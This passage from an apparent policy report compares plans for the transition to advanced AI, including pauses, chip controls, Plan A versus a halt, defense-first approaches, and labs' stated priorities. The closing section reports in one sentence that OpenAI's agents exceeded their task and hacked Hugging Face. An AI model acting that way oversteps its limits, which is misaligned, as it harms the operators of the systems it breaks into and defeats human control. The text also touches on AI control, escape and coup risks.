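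The claim that this conflict exists rests mostly on argument, and its assumptions may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, countries have less reason to race and less reason to attack a country that does. There is little experimental evidence, though Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly attacked the country in the lead.

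They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make limits easier to verify. That looks less likely now that companies use the same kinds of models to serve customers and to do AI research.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, while moderate doubt leaves more room for a stable pause. Visible progress by a national project could raise that confidence and make a later agreement harder to reach, even if the project began as insurance in case negotiations failed. Rendall and colleagues instead recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and with others, without provoking a race.

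### A pause that only some developers keep

Coordination can undermine alignment when only some developers hold back. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, adding that developers who stopped alone would lose their ability to do safety research. Its policy also says this situation has not yet arisen, so the claim is still a prediction. One reply is that a developer can't be called careful if it always keeps up with a careless rival.

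*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to explain why a rival six months behind might need a year to catch up with a country that pauses alone. In the model, the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but its progress slows as the gap closes because fewer of those ideas are left to learn from.

In Gan's model, some rules that make the leader safer make the world less safe. If the rival keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk or a rule that companies may do AI research only with older models lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that someone does. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of development, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the rival catch up then. Gan also assumes that the rival's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Requiring companies to reserve computing power for customers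 and safety research spreads the delay more evenly across development.

A pause can become fragile even if both countries keep it. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed development would take less and less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Once that time falls below 6.9 months, the burden of deterring cheating exceeds the agreement's value to at least one country.

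| Terms of the agreement | How long the countries can sustain it |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

None of these comes close to the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. The exact figures mean little, because Gan had to assume what the agreement is worth to each country, but the direction seems right. Slowing the growth of computing power during a pause would also help the agreement last longer, which is an argument for the stricter halt that the MIRI team considered, in which chip factories would close. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the *AI 2040* team themselves see roughly a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, which is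 about 6% a year at a constant rate.

If a deal collapses, the chips accumulated during the pause could suddenly make AI progress very fast. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that Davidson worries about this "dry tinder" and that the plan would address it partly through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would keep its newest computers within the other's reach, so a country could lose them if it broke the deal.

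A pause can lower the total risk even if development restarts faster afterward. In Gan's study of risk ceilings, a year's pause at the start of the dangerous period adds about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard during the pause but removes about 0.20 afterward, because the developer spends less time running each dangerous model. Even if researchers learned nothing during the pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 70%. This result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the danger from each month of training. If the danger grows faster than that, a sudden restart could cancel the benefit.

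### Safety rules that lower safety

Regulation can also reduce safety by encouraging one company to leave the work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. Each can add safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds. In the paper's simplest example, the product's revenue equals its final safety level. Suppose the two companies split that revenue equally.

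Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must now reach 0.49 by itself. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was before the rule. Solving the example for other minimum levels gives:

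| Minimum required of the specialist | Safety added by the developer | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1.00, with 0.50 also required of the developer | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In this example, the rule backfires when it applies only to the specialist and sets a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, a little below what the companies would have achieved anyway. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one works. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the companies share revenue and their costs rise in this way.

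Binding both companies avoids the problem and can make both better off. Each earns 0.25 in the last row of the table, because each can count on the other to do its share. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The effect has been modeled but not observed, and it isn't an argument against every weak rule. New York and California place their new safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, so their laws don't have this flaw. But the effect is a good reason to be wary of proposals to regulate only how people use AI. For example, a hospital that had to guarantee the safety of its software might take over safety work that the AI developer could have done much more cheaply.

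### Defenses that arm attackers or weaken limits

People who build defenses have to study attacks, and what they learn can help attackers. Researchers who design drugs with AI normally penalize molecules that the model predicts to be toxic. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues rewarded toxicity instead, and within six hours their model proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. This showed that the same tool can serve both purposes, but they didn't make any of the chemicals, so it didn't show that the tool would let an amateur build a weapon.

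Defensive work in cybersecurity can also help attackers. Anthropic's reports on open-source flaws that maintainers haven't yet fixed would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole them. Defenders reduce this danger by staging releases and telling maintainers privately before publishing anything. They can also choose defenses that don't require detailed knowledge of attacks, such as air filters to protect against viruses.

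Spreading AI widely for defense makes limits on AI harder to enforce, because more people can reach the frontier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that publishing a model's weights helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating, but also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. In Gan's model, a rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

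But defense can also make agreement easier. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner of a race would gain less, and the winner gains less if other countries are hard to attack. So whether defense conflicts with an agreement depends on the kind of defense. Verified software and clean indoor air protect people without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. The highly capable personal AI that Buterin wants everyone to have would be very hard to combine with a halt.

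## How do combined plans put the three in order?

Work on one route can undermine another, so a combined plan has to settle when to start each route and what must happen first. The most detailed combined plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments step in and delay it until 2040.

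Plan A starts with coordination. It argues that alignment will take years to solve, and that companies won't have those years while they race. Alignment is still the bottleneck, because under the plan governments don't allow superintelligence until researchers know how to align it. Defense comes later and plays a smaller part.

### From a deal on chips to a handoff

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments start by taking control of AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can ensure that new ones go to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of them.

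All of these chips go to licensed data centers, where each country can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that it would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

Companies keep training new models in these data centers, but only up to a capability ceiling, which the two countries raise together as fast as they think is safe. The companies must publish how they train their models, and people anywhere can use the results. The plan doesn't need a global regulator, because each country regulates its own companies and the others can see how well it does so.

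In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities because AI now matches the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might plausibly do it in a few years.

The handoff comes around 2040 and covers more than AI research. People give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy. The peace then no longer depends on human leaders keeping their word. Superintelligence comes only after the handoff. The dates can move because the governments can extend the pause until alignment is solved, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the aligned AI systems asked for that long.

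The opening date may already be too late. In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election, the new president makes the deal in 2029, and monitoring is ready in 2030. But in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, companies would have to slow down well before governments could inspect anything.

Kokotajlo had already changed the first step by July. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, for example by making them use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers build largely on American research, so slowing the American companies would slow them too.

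Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Where defense and public reasoning come in

According to Mowshowitz, a small fraction of the wealth that AI produces in the scenario pays for defensive technology. Restrictions provide more of the protection. AI makes the economy grow so fast that a country could outgrow and then crush its rival, and someone could turn the technology that cures cancer into a biological weapon. The countries therefore confine AI-run industry to special zones that they all monitor.

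This is a late start for defense, since hackers already use AI and most buildings have no protection against a new virus. In a response to Plan A that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin is unsure whether superintelligence will arrive soon, so he is only open-minded about a slowdown. But he wants people to start on secure software and pandemic protection now, because both are worth having either way. Plan A doesn't prevent this, and a combined plan would be better if it began with that work.

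Better public reasoning has a larger role, because the scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions and their good judgment has to be explained. In the scenario, AI forecasters build up a strong record, and voters, journalists and politicians come to rely on AI advisers that they have good reason to trust.

The hardest political decisions come before these tools are mature, so leaders have to agree to the deal and set the first capability ceilings with little more help than they have today. One critic points out that people can start building such tools without better AI, since user-written notes correcting misleading social media posts worked without language models. If so, better tools for public reasoning belong near the start of the plan.

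### Why not go more slowly?

Alexander gives several reasons why the two countries shouldn't take fifty years:

- Deals decay. Arms-control agreements have often lapsed within a few decades, and some within a few years.
- Hidden chips catch up. If a country kept the missing 1.5% of chips and used them for military AI, it would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, by the AI Futures Project's calculation.
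- Hardware improves. Once a university's computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might do it.
- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime, and advanced AI could help with them.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers. Nobody could link that many in secret, but if the number of devices grew tenfold, 0.5–1% of them would be enough.

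The Plan A team worries more about the deal failing than about hidden chips. One member, replying to a comment on Mowshowitz's post, estimated a roughly 10% chance that a hidden project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 35–40% chance that such a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, though he stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Combined with the team's estimate of about 50% within ten years, this implies a risk of about 8–10% a year in the first five years and 4–5% a year in the next five. The deal would be most fragile while it is new, so researchers can't count on having time at the end for their most important work.

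For this reason, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the authors, argues against making time itself the goal, because it matters more how much useful safety work gets done, whether researchers study AI that resembles the dangerous kind, and whether companies can accept a high safety tax. For example, countries could ban models that reason in a form people can't read, and make up for the lost performance with more chips. A long pause before the invention of the transformer would have given researchers plenty of time, but they might have had to discard most of what they learned.

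The same author compares three ways of spending the next decade:

| What happens | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of strict limits on computing power, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, and the first seems to assume that the deal lasts for ten years. If half of all such deals collapsed, and a collapse reduced the chance of a great future to 20%, Plan A's overall chance would be about 58%. That is still far better than no slowdown, but the advantage over a cruder slowdown would depend on how likely that slowdown was to last.

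### The chips that pile up during the deal

Plan A would raise capability mainly by adding chips, because inspectors can guard chips but can't stop algorithms from spreading. Davidson worries that this adds to the "dry tinder", the computing power that would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040.

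American companies would build their new data centers in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's newest chips. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If the two countries destroy each other's data centers, both fall back on stored chips that reflect the balance before the deal. China would then have a tenth as much computing power as the United States, compared with more than half before the strikes. To keep the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and accept enormous economic damage.

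This is a serious flaw, but how serious depends on what researchers have learned by then. A very fast race in 2035 might be less dangerous than a slower one in 2030 if people had found out how to align AI in between. Someone who thinks the default risk is only 10% could expect a collapse of the deal to make things far worse, while someone who puts it at 99% would expect a collapse to add little risk.

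Davidson leans toward the opposite order, freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly, mostly because this keeps options open. If the software becomes too hard to align, governments can add chips later, whereas a government that has let companies build thousands of data centers will be very reluctant to destroy them. But better software can leak to hidden projects, and the more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read.

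Publishing research involves a similar trade-off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that if companies published all their training code and algorithms, a hidden project could use about 38% of the progress in capabilities, but the wider world would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions. If researchers and auditors instead worked in sealed facilities with almost no communication, only 7% of the progress would leak, but outsiders would learn almost nothing.

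### The dispute with Plan S

Under Plan S, states would stop AI development instead of slowing it. Lifland considers a version in which they halt for at least three to five years, then resume much more slowly than in Plan A. He thinks this would be much better than racing or one developer using up its lead, but worse than Plan A.

Lifland's main reason is the risk that the deal collapses. If it collapsed after three years of Plan A, researchers would already have used better AI for alignment research, and governments would have used it to make better decisions. After three years of a halt, they would have had only the extra time. He also guesses that a halt would be more likely to collapse, because better AI could help stabilize a deal, though he isn't confident about this.

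An invented example shows how the choice depends on the deal's stability. Suppose both plans succeed if the deal lasts, and that it collapses with probability d. After a collapse, the risk of catastrophe is 45% under Plan S but only 30% under Plan A, because researchers have learned more. Under Plan A, however, there is also a chance x that regulators approve a system that turns out to be catastrophic. The total risk is 0.45d for Plan S and x + (1 − x)0.3d for Plan A, so Plan A is safer if

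x < 0.15d / (1 − 0.3d).

Lifland's estimate gives a d of about 0.375, so Plan A is safer as long as x is below about 6%. If d were only 0.1, x would have to be below 1.5%. Lifland agrees that if deals were very stable, Plan S would be about as good as Plan A and perhaps better. If the accumulated chips made a collapse under Plan A at least as dangerous as one under Plan S, Plan S would be safer whatever the value of x.

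Supporters of Plan S expect x to be high. A halt needs only the simple rule that nobody trains new AI until there is very strong agreement that it is safe. Plan A requires regulators to judge one proposed step after another, and nobody has yet shown how to write rules that separate good safety cases from bad ones. For example, an Indian company might publish a new training method that supposedly just makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics might suspect that the model has also become smarter, even though the standard tests don't show it. American officials would then have to decide whether to challenge India's regulator while dealing with dozens of other complaints.

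In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of Plan A's authors conceded that governments would have to "muddle through" such cases, but thought this would still be a significant improvement on the present. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers the opposite complaint, from a Google DeepMind policy lead who thinks the plan decides too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error.

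A halt also has precedents in human cloning, which scientists have largely avoided, and nuclear power, which many countries held back. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* adds that Plan A has many more points of failure and that political momentum favors a halt. But the precedents are imperfect, because secretly cloning people would give a country little power over its rivals, while a secret AI project would give it far more. A halt would increase that advantage. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would hardly matter in a world full of expert-level AI, but it could be decisive if everyone else had stopped.

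The most serious objection is that AI as capable as the best experts is already too dangerous. Critics doubt that dozens of companies would use the best safety methods every time, for years, without one bad mistake. Some also think the work AI does well isn't the bottleneck in alignment research, so accepting the extra danger would achieve little. The success of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers is only a partial answer, because they worked on failures that benchmarks can measure.

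Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects that people and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He thinks people would probably carry on even if the systems honestly advised them to back off. But he can imagine an unusually competent and lucky humanity heeding the warning and switching to Plan S.

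Governments could settle much of the disagreement later. Both plans need them to find the chips, inspect the data centers and stop the race, and Plan A includes a pause of about a year. Governments could do all of this before deciding how long the pause should last. By then they would know more about whether regulators can judge safety cases and whether the deal looks stable, the two questions on which the sides disagree.

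### Starting with bargaining or with defense

Nora Ammann's path to collective flourishing, described in a draft written with help from Claude Opus 4.5, starts with many small agreements instead of one large deal. Ammann fears that a single actor will seize control, and that unrestrained competition will slowly wear away what people value. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because it costs too much to find partners, check facts, negotiate and enforce promises. AI could lower these costs by negotiating for people and letting them prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets.

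Groups that cooperate in this way could pay for shared defenses, such as secure software and screening of gene synthesis, that no single member has enough reason to buy. The benefits would attract new members, who would make the next agreement easier. The gains might be unequal. If Alice starts with two units of wealth and Bob with one, and both double their wealth every year, Alice always has twice as much, but Bob reaches each level only a year after she does. Ammann thinks that delay may be acceptable.

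In this plan, coordination and defense grow together, and alignment only has to be good enough for people to trust AI as a negotiator and ally. Ammann thinks existing methods can produce essentially aligned systems. The plan also needs gradual progress and several developers of similar strength, and Ammann accepts that it may not help much if AI takes off quickly. The November forecasts make it riskier to assume gradual progress. But tools for reaching and checking agreements would also help with Plan A or Plan S, so people have good reason to build them now.

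Eric Drexler makes defense the basis for cooperation between states. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that governments race because they think mutual security is technically impossible. Advanced AI could change that by designing defensive weapons that can't be used to attack, and inspections that prove they can't. In Drexler's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 95 if both choose security. If one side dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek dominance, either might win.

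These payoffs alone don't favor cooperation. A state whose rival chose security would get 100 by dominating it and only 95 by cooperating. Good defenses are what change the answer. Suppose an attempt to dominate a well-defended rival succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves both sides at 0, and that a race between two states seeking dominance is worth 0 to each on average. Let q be the chance that the rival chooses security. Choosing security is then better if

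95q − 100p(1 − q) > 100pq, or q > p/0.95.

If attempts at domination always succeed, no amount of trust is enough, but if defenses cut the chance of success to 20%, a state needs to be only about 21% confident in its rival. Imperfect defenses can therefore be enough, provided both governments believe they work.

Drexler also expects institutions built around winning to resist the change. A government that understands the option can press its rival to accept it, preferably by pointing out that an arms race threatens both countries rather than by making threats. Weapons makers could switch from offensive to defensive systems, so they would have less to lose than under an ordinary disarmament treaty.

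But Drexler assumes that people can already steer AI at or near the level of superintelligence. Someone has to solve much of the alignment problem before AI can design the defenses, and the race continues until then. Defensive stability is therefore more useful for helping rivals live with powerful AI than for helping them survive its arrival. It might suit the later years of Plan A, when AI as capable as the best experts could design the defenses and inspections.

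### Plans that can survive a wrong assumption

Each of these plans depends on conditions that may turn out to be false. A depth-first plan follows one path, in which each step relies on the one before it. Google DeepMind's alignment plan, for example, depends on at least eight conditions. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be about 43%.

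A breadth-first plan includes several paths that need different conditions, so it can succeed even if some paths fail. DeepMind's plan has some of this breadth because it uses AI control as a second line of defense. Barnett and Scher's comparison of a halt with three other scenarios is broader, since it considers what a good outcome would require in each.

Pursuing several paths helps less when they share a weakness. Plan A, Ammann's path and Drexler's defenses all need AI that people can trust, so all three could fail if alignment is very hard. A halt doesn't need trustworthy AI, so it is a valuable backup even for people who prefer Plan A. Pursuing several paths also takes money and attention, and a half-finished treaty or defense may protect nobody.

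People also need to know when to change paths. The arguments for and against the plans suggest some possible conditions:

| What people learn | Possible switch |
|---|---|
| Alignment research stalls, or trusted AI systems advise stopping | From Plan A to a halt |
| Regulators judge safety cases well, but the halt looks unstable | From a halt to careful development under Plan A |
| Inspectors can detect cheating within hours, and governments can quickly disable chips | From slow software progress to adding chips |
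| The deal collapses | From joint restraint to a leader spending its lead on alignment |

Some people have already stated such conditions. One supporter of Plan S would think better of Plan A if corruption in the American government fell significantly after the 2028 election and AI tools began to improve public reasoning. Buterin suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could agree beforehand on triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. If enough of these happened within a set time, both sides would become much more open to a slowdown. Both could accept this arrangement, since skeptics don't expect the triggers to occur and worried people expect that they will.

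Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since people have often rushed past warning signs they once considered obvious. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is a recent example. Buterin's triggers could also come too late, because a super-pandemic could kill millions before anyone slowed down. Earlier signs, such as AI taking over most of a company's research, would leave more time but be easier to dispute.

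Since people will probably switch plans late, it makes sense to begin with steps they can reverse or would want under any plan. Finding the chips and preparing inspections would help with both Plan A and Plan S, and secure software would be useful even without a deal. Publishing every algorithm cannot be undone, so governments could let outside auditors examine the research first, and require full publication only once they were confident they could find hidden projects.

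## Which labs, groups and strategists favor which order?

The people who would have to start these plans, or switch between them, disagree about the order, and many have never published one. Several positions changed in 2026, so the best evidence of what an organization puts first is its own latest strategy document. In the table, "first" means the problem an organization treats as the precondition for a good outcome. "Stated" means that the organization ranks the routes itself, and "inferred" marks every other placement.

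A company that calls for a slowdown gives up nothing until one begins, so the last column compares each document with what the organization behind it releases, signs, funds or lobbies for.

For some organizations, the documents give little evidence of which order they favor. Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is still a draft. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), but that paper mostly classifies other people's beliefs. It also quotes *Keep the Future Human*, in which Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, writes that "we have no idea" how to align very advanced systems.

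Signatures are even weaker evidence of which order a group favors. The heads of MIRI, ControlAI, PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety all signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticized Anthropic in November 2026. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed it.

| Body | Puts first | Document | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
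| Anthropic | Inferred: alignment, with coordination needed for any large slowdown | Responsible Scaling Policy and Amodei's pacing essay (2026) | Mixed: funds alignment research but competes at the frontier |
| OpenAI | Inferred: coordination | Lehane's policy essay (2026) | Mixed: signed the White House Accord but keeps building stronger models without a deal |
| Google DeepMind | Inferred: alignment | Shah and colleagues' technical approach (2025) | Partly fits: its leadership has also called for limits or binding human control |
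| Microsoft | Inferred: alignment | Draft code of conduct (2026) | Too early to judge |
| Meta | Unclear | White House Accord (2026), which doesn't rank the routes | Set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence |
| MIRI | Stated: coordination | Draft international agreement (2025) | Fits: argues publicly against the race |
| ControlAI | Inferred: coordination | Three-doctrines paper (2025) | Fits: campaigns against building superintelligence |
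| PauseAI | Inferred: coordination | Its name and campaign | Fits: its leaders signed the statement on Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | Inferred: coordination | Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | Fits: organized a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause |
| Center for AI Safety | Inferred: coordination, through deterrence | *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by its director and others | Fits: led the statement on Anthropic |
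| AI Futures Project | Stated: coordination, to give researchers time for alignment | *AI 2040* (2026) | Fits: also wants the industry to slow down now |
| Redwood Research | Inferred: alignment | Greenblatt's ranking of plans (2025) | Partly fits: Greenblatt also worked on *AI 2040* |
| Forethought | Inferred: defense, in the form of institutions that can resist a coup | *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) | Partly fits: also works on how to design a slowdown |
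| Vitalik Buterin | Stated: defense | Essays on defensive acceleration and his reply to Plan A | Fits: his essay inspired a program for defensive startups |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Stated: defense | *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | Little to compare: they are academics and don't sell AI |
| US government | Inferred: none of the three, but keeping its lead | White House Accord and officials' remarks (2026) | Mostly fits: tightened chip limits, though it also agreed to a warning channel with China |
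| Chinese government | Inferred: coordination | Xi's appeal for joint work on safety (2026) | Mixed: drafted limits on AI hacking tools but hasn't publicly offered inspections |
| European Union | Inferred: coordination, through law | AI Act | Fits: can now restrict models and fine their providers |

Only four of the 18 labs, groups and strategists state an order, and none of the four sells frontier models. The number of rows in each camp is weak evidence of its overall support, because listing more campaign groups would raise the count for coordination.

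A group's position is weaker evidence when it serves the group's interests. Putting alignment first lets a company keep training and selling models while it works on the problem, so the same view is more informative when it comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI. But this report classifies Redwood as alignment-first based only on Greenblatt's writing, and he considers an international slowdown much safer.

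A campaign group loses no revenue by asking for a halt, so a company's support for binding limits on itself would be stronger evidence of conviction than a campaign group's call for a halt. Anthropic's lobbying is therefore especially useful for judging its convictions.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that it was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. Anthropic still promises to put humanity's benefit first, but it now has public shareholders who want profits.

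The Center for AI Safety had released the statement a day earlier, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to amass power.

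In its announcement, the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They share a complaint about one company's power, which doesn't commit them to a treaty, alignment research or any other strategy.

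The charge about the pause is accurate. Anthropic argued in its defense that a developer stopping alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the result as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Both arguments can be right, since a company may gain nothing by stopping alone and still make the race worse by saying that it won't stop.

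Amodei's own account supports much of the charge about racing. On the day of the listing, he told CNBC that AI-assisted research was like having a car that could suddenly go 200 miles per hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic's idea of pacing was perhaps to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build the model well. On those figures, a company that paces itself sacrifices much of the possible speed but still moves 50% faster than before, which gives outsiders less time to prepare.

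Anthropic has also seen an advantage in being first. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people pay little attention to safety and how it will go if they are obsessed with it. This is the usual alignment-first case for competing, that if someone is going to build the technology, a careful developer should be among the leaders. Neither of his remarks that day addressed the dropped commitment or the lobbying, so they don't fully answer the statement.

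Anthropic had already addressed part of the lobbying charge in October, after someone leaked its draft federal AI safety bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the explanation from Anthony Cimino, head of the company's federal affairs team, and objects to most of it.

- The bill would override some state laws. Cimino said that Congress should do this only in exchange for a stronger national standard, and promised to make the states' remaining powers clearer. Mowshowitz thought the standard on offer wasn't strong enough to justify the trade.
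- The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards, with support from an independent evaluator. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly but also to guard against abuse. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to block the model first and argue about it afterward, because some AI failures can't be undone.
- Cimino said that the bill took its threshold for catastrophic risk from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz agreed that it was too high.

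Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's pacing essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. The draft does not include the coordinated slowdown that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for. Cimino's explanation is reasonable for October 2026, but it will become less convincing if later drafts leave these ideas out too.

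The leaked bill doesn't fully support the charge of weakening safety laws. It would have created a new federal power to stop a model, and Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. But he doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes one critic's harsher allegations that Anthropic tried to weaken or kill strong rules in the EU, California and New York, for example by opposing independent agencies and enforcement before any harm occurs. However, a company can oppose a particular enforcement power without opposing regulation in general.

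Anthropic's IPO filing is modest evidence that its safety message is more than branding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company warned investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". If the message were only marketing, the company would have less reason to keep it when it might also invite retaliation. The evidence is only modest because such filings list almost every conceivable risk.

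Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a more careful criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is wrong to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one could do it more safely than a competitor. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. His example of a missed chance is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, and maintained that Coxon's main concern wasn't Anthropic. Coxon, who had written that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", rejected that account almost immediately.

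Soares's test works well for the whole table because it judges a company by what it does to make restraint possible for everyone. Anthropic partly passes. It has offered outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help rivals trust each other, but it hasn't yet included a slowdown in the laws it proposes.

Anthropic appears to put alignment first and to want coordination as long as it doesn't have to move before its rivals. How good that position looks depends on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz says the company looks great if you think the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If they go well beyond those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

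### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has published draft rules for its models rather than a plan for the transition. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company wants the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026).

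Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the code, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. A model that obeyed the code would not have gone beyond its task and hacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did.

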